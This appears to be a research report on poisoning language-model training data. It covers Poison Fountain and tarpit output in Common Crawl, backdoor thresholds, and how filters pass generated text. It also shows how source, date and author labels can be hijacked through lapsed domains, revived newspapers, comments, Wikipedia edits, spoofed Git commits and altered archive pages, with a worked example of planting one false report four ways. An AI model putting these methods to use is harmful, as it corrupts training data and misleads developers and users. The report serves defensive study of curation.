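Poison Fountain appears more prominent in discussion than in crawl data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's first six monthly archives of 2026 for output from Poison Fountain and from tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. They confirmed 564 distinct documents, all from sites run by the tools' developers. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The one independent Poison Fountain site they could identify did not appear in Common Crawl. The count covers only sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. Common Crawl had also stored 4,353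 generated documents from two sites that no post in the researchers' data disclosed, both run by the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine.

According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, Poison Fountain's supporters were encouraged by the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. The 564 documents exceed that number, but they lack the shared trigger phrase that made the backdoor work. Most are strings of half-connected words from the tarpits. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train any models on this material, so its effect is unknown.

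They tested how much of Poison Fountain's text would pass published filters, and the result depended heavily on the pipeline. The filters of the DCLM corpus passed 0.1% of the text, FineWeb's passed 13.0%, and those of C4, an older corpus, passed 50.8%. Graf and colleagues used only one pipeline, so their 0.13% for comments may not apply to others. The removals also depended on the text's form. A single rule about words without letters accounted for most of them, and it removed genuine technical manuals even more often. The filters of StarCoder2, a programming model, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's computer code, almost the same rate as for real code.

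At least one generated page has passed from a web crawl into a training dataset. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb and found one page from a maze generated by a tarpit called Nepenthes. Its timestamp matched a Common Crawl capture to the second, so they could be sure that both records came from the same visit. The Common Crawl archives they searched contained 36 pages from that maze.

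A filter that looks at style won't recognise these mistakes, so the researchers suggest checking facts and code, and using the activists' own announcements. Public posts led them to the three sites behind the 564 documents, but none of the posts they collected disclosed the two Iocaine sites, which supplied far more documents. A curator could also fetch a sample of pages twice, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser, and examine any whose two versions differ completely.

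### Separating comments from pages

For comment sections, Graf and colleagues propose that extractors separate what visitors write from the main text. A curator could then drop the comments, or keep them and apply stricter filters. Dropping them is simple and would block most text planted this way, but it would also remove corrections and expert replies. If the comments are kept, the extractor could also store each one with its account name and time, which the paper doesn't discuss, so that a 2026 comment no longer passes as part of a 2012 article. On a forum, keeping users' posts is the only sensible option, because removing them would leave nothing.

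Comparing crawls could help to date the text. If a page's 2013 capture lacks a comment that appears in its 2026 capture, somebody added it in between. Graf and colleagues suggest treating such pages as higher risk. This check works only if the curator has kept an earlier capture. A pipeline that keeps only the latest of several near-copies, as Olmo 3's does, will tend to choose the version with the most recent comments. Keeping the earliest capture of an old article would exclude later comments, but would also lose any corrections its publisher made.

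Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would penalise many small blogs for their comment settings, however good their writing is. It seems fairer to give less weight only to the comments, once an extractor can identify them.

Website owners can require an account, limit how fast people post, and moderate what appears. WordPress accounts for about 85% of the pages with comment systems in Graf and colleagues' larger count, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites. Requiring accounts would mainly deter bulk posting. It would not have stopped the Zurich experiment, whose comments all came from registered accounts.

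Reddit says it is getting better at finding such accounts. It told AdNews that its newer tools blocked 23 million views of spam a day and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) adds that Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes daily. These figures don't show how much Reddit missed. Its detections could still help developers who license its text, if Reddit told them which accounts it later removed. Developers could then delete those accounts' posts before the next training run, including posts that had looked genuine when Reddit first supplied them.

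## Which routes give control of the source, date or author label

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) notes that developers usually discard a document's source, author and date before training, so a model ordinarily learns only from the wording. A false label can still help planted text get past a blocklist or into a favoured collection. But researchers found in 2025 that training is more efficient when the model also sees each page's address. Developers who adopt this method pass the source label to the model even when it is misleading.

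### Training with source labels

Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, putting each site's domain name before its documents. The model averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A model trained without the domain names averaged 55.7% after 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. The gain in accuracy is small, and each figure comes from a single training run, but a method that needs a third less training data is attractive to developers.

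The researchers then replaced every domain name with a random string, using the same string for all documents from the same site. The average was again 56.7%, so the efficiency gain requires only a label that groups documents by site, not a meaningful name such as "wikipedia". Keeping just the ending of each address, such as "org", lost about half of the gain.

The words in a web address affect how the trained model answers. When Gao and colleagues put the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, before commonsense questions, the model got 53.6% right, compared with 60.9% when they used the address of a trivia site.

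Random strings might therefore give some protection against imitation newspaper sites. A copy of *The Washington Post* at a slightly different address would get its own string, so the model could not use the label to connect it to the real newspaper. With readable addresses, some of the newspaper's associations might carry over. But random strings would not help with a lapsed domain, because the buyer's pages would get the same string as the previous owner's. Nobody appears to have tested either case.

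Two follow-up studies trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, giving them the full address of each page. In the first, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi needed only 60 billion tokens to match the performance of ordinary training on 100 billion. The benefit appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without the examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 46.9% and the ordinary model 46.7%. They also tried the recipe from Gao and colleagues and found no gain, possibly because they used different data and tests.

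Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that detailed quality scores gave similar savings, so addresses are not the only labels that help. They also found that the full address worked better than the domain alone. A site's owner chooses everything after the domain, which can include a headline or a date, so even an address that the crawler records accurately can contain false information about the text.

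To test what the models had learned about authorship, researchers in the same study trained small classifiers to identify which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article, using only a model's internal activity as it read the text. The classifiers did best on models trained with addresses or detailed topics. Nobody had given these models author labels, so they had probably become better at recognising writing style.

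At least one released model has learned from such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how the model's developers began each training text with a line giving its content type, language, domain and source. For part of the training, the model learned to predict this line as well as the text.

Labels can also influence which facts a model gives. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with and without labels giving each source's address, country and continent. They asked both kinds of model questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and named the country in the prompt. At three billion parameters, models trained with labels shifted correctly between two countries on 24.1% of question pairs, compared with 21.4% for models trained without them. At one billion, the shares were 7.8% and 6.0%. The labels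 made a modest difference, as most of the ability to switch came from naming the country in the prompt.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the effect of a source label with an equation. Suppose a corpus comes from Wikipedia and Reddit. If *h* is the text so far, *x* the next token and *f* the source, an ordinary model predicts

*p*(*x* | *h*) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *p*(*x* | *h*, *f*) *p*(*f* | *h*).

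The last term is the model's estimate of the source, inferred from the wording. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can change that estimate and therefore the prediction. A model that receives *f* as a label uses *p*(*x* | *h*, *f*) directly.

If the planted share of the text under each label matters, as the equation also suggests, a small site's label is much easier to take over than a large one's, though no experiment has measured this. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 genuine articles from a closed newspaper and 3,000 from the domain's new owner. The planted articles are a negligible share of the corpus but three quarters of what the model learns as that newspaper's text. The same 3,000 articles would be only about 0.05% of the English Wikipedia.

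A developer who writes labels as ordinary text also has to prevent pages from imitating them. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi put each label between two special tokens added to the model's vocabulary. *Steerable by Design* uses a separate input that page text cannot alter, but its signals describe the content instead of naming the site.

### Whether models believe some sources more

Learning how a newspaper writes is different from believing what it reports. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested belief with invented sources in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about famous people, replacing each name with a meaningless alias. Separate statements linked each alias to a person, and each began with one of two random strings that served as its source. The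 statements always matched the answers when they began with the first string and never when they began with the second.

The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with one string and some with the other, but without any questions that could show which statements were right. The model later did better on questions about aliases from statements with the reliable string. It had apparently learned to absorb more from a source that had been right before. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions and was larger in larger models.

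In a variation, the strings were right only 95% of the time. The model then relied more on the string than on whether a particular statement fitted the answers. If models treat real websites the same way, someone who takes over an accurate site could get a model to accept false claims because the site's earlier claims were true. But the data were artificial, and on a more direct test, the model learned statements with a completely new string better than those with the reliable one. That result doesn't fit the explanation, and the researchers could not account for it.

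Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) found little sign that citing credible names makes models more likely to believe false claims. They fine-tuned models on documents asserting false facts, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. The models believed the false facts about equally in each case. Making the documents more direct and more consistent with each other had a much larger effect.

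The two experiments are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the source an almost perfect indicator of truth, whereas Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever reputation the names already had. Slocum and colleagues also put the names inside the documents and normally trained on 40,000 documents, perhaps so many that naming a famous institution made little further difference. Real source labels fall between these cases, since some sites are more accurate than others but none is always right.

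*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can make models rely heavily on a label. Jia and Wu fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which a note reading "Reward: 5" always stood beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without the note. A nonsense word worked as well as "Reward", and telling the models to ignore the note barely reduced the effect.

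These percentages don't apply to source labels, because a website's name never points directly to the answer as such a note does. But a developer who trains with source labels could use the same testing method, keeping each question the same and changing only the label to see whether the answer changes. An ordinary test would have missed the models' dependence on the note, because they still answered most questions correctly without it.

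Two other studies examine how models treat sources given in the prompt, as in retrieval. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that a source's characteristics influence which of two conflicting claims a model accepts. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found no model that consistently trusted the more reliable source, and Llama models tended to trust whichever source came first. Neither study shows what models learn about sources in pretraining. No published experiment appears to have compared the effects of planting the same false claim in a pretraining corpus under a trusted and an untrusted site's label.

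### The routes compared

The table uses four terms for how much control each route gives over a label. A label is "freely set" if the person planting the text chooses it, and "inherited" if the text takes on a label that someone else established. It is "fixed by someone else" if a platform writes it for the new text, and "absent" if the dataset normally has no such label. "Demonstrated" means somebody has documented the label on real pages, in a real dataset or in altered copies of stored pages. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the label is made.

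| Route | Source | Date | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domain in an index | Inherited (demonstrated) | Absent (inferred) | Absent (inferred) |
| Lapsed domain in a later crawl | Inherited (demonstrated) | Freely set (inferred) | Freely set (inferred) |
| Wikipedia edit | Inherited (inferred) | Fixed by someone else (inferred) | Absent from the article (inferred) |
| Revived or copied publication | Inherited if revived; a copy can freely set only its displayed name (both demonstrated) | Freely set (demonstrated) | Freely set (demonstrated) |
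| New site network | Freely set, but with no earlier reputation (demonstrated) | Freely set (inferred) | Freely set (inferred) |
| Forum post | Inherited (demonstrated) | Fixed by someone else (inferred) | Freely set (demonstrated) |
| Comment on another's page | Inherited (demonstrated) | Inherited from the article (inferred) | Inherited from the article (inferred) |

The date column refers to the date attached to the text. The crawler separately records when it fetched each page, and none of these routes changes that record.

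Reviving a publication gives the most control. The new owner gets a known address and can put any name and date on the page, as the operators of TUAW did with posts dated 2004. A new network can set the same labels, but under a name that readers and curators have no reason to trust. An index gives control only of the content at an address. Some captions are celebrities' names, but they identify the person in the photograph, not the photographer.

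A comment takes all three labels from the page, provided the curator stores one set for the whole document.

Forum users can choose their author label when they register, but it is hard to change later, so repeated posts under a false identity leave a trail. Wikipedia's full edit history keeps a similar record, but training text taken from a dump of current articles may not include it.

### One false article by four routes

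Suppose somebody in 2026 invents a report that a bridge in a small town failed a safety inspection in May 2012. They publish it on the revived site of the town's old newspaper and on a new site, add it to the town's Wikipedia article, and post a short version as a comment under a 2012 story about the bridge on the site of a newspaper that still operates. If all four texts reached a corpus with their labels, the records might look like this.

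| Route | Source | Time of the crawl or edit | Date on the page | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived newspaper | The old newspaper's domain | 2026 | May 2012 | A former reporter |
| New site | An unfamiliar domain | 2026 | May 2012 | An invented reporter |
| Wikipedia edit | Wikipedia | 2026 | None | An account name, in the full history only |
| Comment | The working newspaper's domain | 2026 | May 2012 | The reporter who wrote the story |

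The records for the revived newspaper and for the comment on the working newspaper's site would look almost identical to a program. Each has a local newspaper's address, a date in 2012 and a real journalist's name. But the revived site's date and byline are false, while the working newspaper's are correct for its own story and wrong only for the comment. A curator who blocked both domains would lose a genuine newspaper.

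A curator who wanted text from before chatbots became common and relied on the displayed dates would accept three of the four. If the curator required an old capture of the same address, the comment would still pass, because a crawler may well have saved the bridge story in 2013. The revived site could also pass if its owner reused the address of an old article. The curator has to look for an old capture of the words themselves.

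Removing duplicates could also change the labels. If the revived newspaper and the new site both carried the invented report, and a pipeline like Olmo 3's kept only one copy, the order in which the crawler visited the sites would determine whether the report stayed under the newspaper's name.

If a pipeline discards labels, the model would get only the four texts, including any byline or account name the extractor left in. The Wikipedia version could also get extra weight if the curator added Wikipedia as a separate source.

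### Names and dates in code commits

The author and date labels on program code look official but come from the person submitting the code. Most software developers use Git, which records each set of changes as a commit with a name, an email address and two dates. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, displays these records beside the files.

Git doesn't check the name or email address on a commit, and GitHub uses the email address to decide whose profile to show, as Sharma, Kancherla and colleagues explain in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025). In their demonstration with two test accounts, GitHub displayed a commit from one account as the other's work. The commit didn't appear in either account's activity overview, so the person named as its author would probably not have noticed it. In 2021, unknown people added malicious changes to the source code of PHP,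 a widely used programming language, under the names of real contributors.

The dates recorded for a code change are no more secure, because they come from the software of the people handling it. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) distinguishes the author date, when somebody first made the change, from the commit date, when somebody applied it to their own copy of the project. In a large collection of open-source projects, *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (2014) found commit dates as late as the 22nd century and others older than most version-control software. These made up less than a thousandth of the total and were probably mistakes, but they show that impossible dates can stay on record.

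Odd dates are poor evidence of deception, because ordinary work produces many of them. Developers often rebase their changes, reapplying them on top of a newer version of the project. According to *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022), rebasing resets the commit date to the current time but keeps the author date. A gap of several years between the two dates may therefore only mean that somebody rebased an old change.

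GitHub's remedy is to let developers sign commits with a private digital key. It marks a commit as verified if the signature matches a key registered to the account. Sharma and colleagues examined five years of commits in 60 popular projects, excluding those made by bots or through GitHub's website. Only about 10% were verified, ranging from 28.35% in security projects to 2.55% in machine learning projects. A curator who kept only signed commits would lose most genuine work, particularly in machine learning.

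None of these studies looked at training data. A corpus would contain the commit labels only if it included a project's history, not just the finished files. A curator could then mistake a name on GitHub, which the submitter typed, for a label recorded by the platform, like the account behind a forum post.

### Altered pages in web archives

An old capture is the best available evidence for a web page's date, but someone can later change what it displays. In 2017, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner changed how the Wayback Machine displayed a 2011 Reuters page, as they describe in *Rewriting History*. The original page had used material from another domain, which nobody owned by 2017. They bought that domain and used it to replace text and images on the archived page for everyone who viewed it. They switched the change off after confirming that it worked.

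This was possible because an archived page consists of many files, which can come from different sites and times. Sometimes a visitor's browser loaded part of the page from the live web. In other cases, a newly archived file could stand in for a missing older one. Most of the attacks changed what visitors saw without altering the data the archive already held.

Lerner and colleagues told the Wayback Machine's operators about their findings before publishing. The operators blocked archived pages from loading live content and added a feature that shows when each part of a page was captured relative to the page itself. Researchers who cite an archived page can use this feature to spot an image or script from a later year.

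The attack is a greater risk to a person looking at an archived page than to a curator reading stored HTML. Someone who opens a 2011 page to check a suspicious article may see material added later. A program that reads the original HTML from a Common Crawl record doesn't load the missing parts or their replacements, but the curator would still have to trust whoever stored the record. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) gives the example of a private archive whose copy of a NASA page on carbon dioxide changed between July and October of that year. Comparing copies from two independent archives would reveal such a change.

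Site owners can also interfere when an archive captures a page. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) describes owners who control how archives store their sites, in one case by recognising the archive's crawler. The archive would then hold an accurate record of what the server sent, but ordinary visitors might have seen something else. A capture from 2013 is therefore good evidence that the text existed in 2013, but weaker evidence that the site published it to readers.

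### Ownership history for the source label

To check a source label, a curator needs to know whether the site still had the same owner when the crawler visited. The simplest method is to compare the crawl date with the date the domain was last registered. If that registration came after the site earned its reputation, the curator can treat the later text as coming from a new source.

A developer who trains with source labels could also give the domain a new random string as its label from the day its owner changed. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce efficiency little, if at all, since random strings worked as well as real names. The model would still learn from the new owner's text, but under a different label from the old owner's. The idea is untested and needs reasonably accurate dates for changes of ownership.

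Registration records can supply some of these dates, but they miss private sales, probably including TUAW's, and falsely indicate a change of owner when a registration lapses briefly. Company records and news reports can fill some gaps, but nobody could look them up by hand for millions of domains.

Checking ownership history does not detect false text planted through Wikipedia edits, forum posts or comments, because the site never changes hands. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, but this addresses only part of the problem. Ownership history also does not expose a new network of sites that has had the same owner from the start. A curator can only note that the domains are recent and look for other signs that the sites belong together. No published study appears to have tested ownership history on a whole text corpus, so nobody knows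 how much genuine writing filtering by it would remove.

### First captures for the date label

A displayed date is more credible if a crawler saved the same text soon after that date. In the bridge example, the curator would search older crawls for the report's sentences and find none before 2026. The search has to cover other web addresses too, because a genuine article may have moved when its publisher redesigned the site.

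Deciding how closely the wording must match is difficult. If the curator requires an exact match, a publisher's small correction makes an old article look new. If the curator allows small differences, somebody could change one fact in a genuine 2012 article and keep the old date. A new comment under a long article could also get the old date, since nearly all of the page matches. Comparing the two versions passage by passage would catch the added text, but it takes far more computing than looking up an address.

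The check also misses false dates that fall between captures. If a crawler first saved an article in 2014, the article could have been written that year and dated 2012. The check can't confirm the date of a genuine old article that no crawler saved in time. The curator could mark such dates as unconfirmed and keep the text for uses where the date doesn't matter.

An early capture gives no assurance about accuracy. Somebody could have planted a false report in 2012, and its date label would be correct.

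### Platform records for the author label

On Wikipedia and forums, a curator can check a name in the text against the account that posted it. Once somebody has exposed an account, the curator can also remove everything it posted.

But the record identifies an account, not a person, so it would not have exposed the invented identities in the Zurich experiment, and it doesn't show when somebody has sold an account.

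For code, Sharma and colleagues propose using GitHub's own record of events to identify who submitted a commit. This record is harder to fake than the name in the commit, and it works for the 90% of commits without a verified signature. A mismatch between the name in the record and the name in the commit doesn't prove deception, though, because trusted members of open-source projects often submit changes that other people wrote. Git has separate author and submitter fields for this purpose.

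For most web pages, no outside platform has recorded who wrote the text. The byline on a revived newspaper, for example, comes from the site's owner. A curator can ask the named journalist whether they wrote the article, as reporters did with the *Daily Tidings*, but only for a handful of articles. For the rest, leaving the author label blank would be safer than giving a model an unchecked name.
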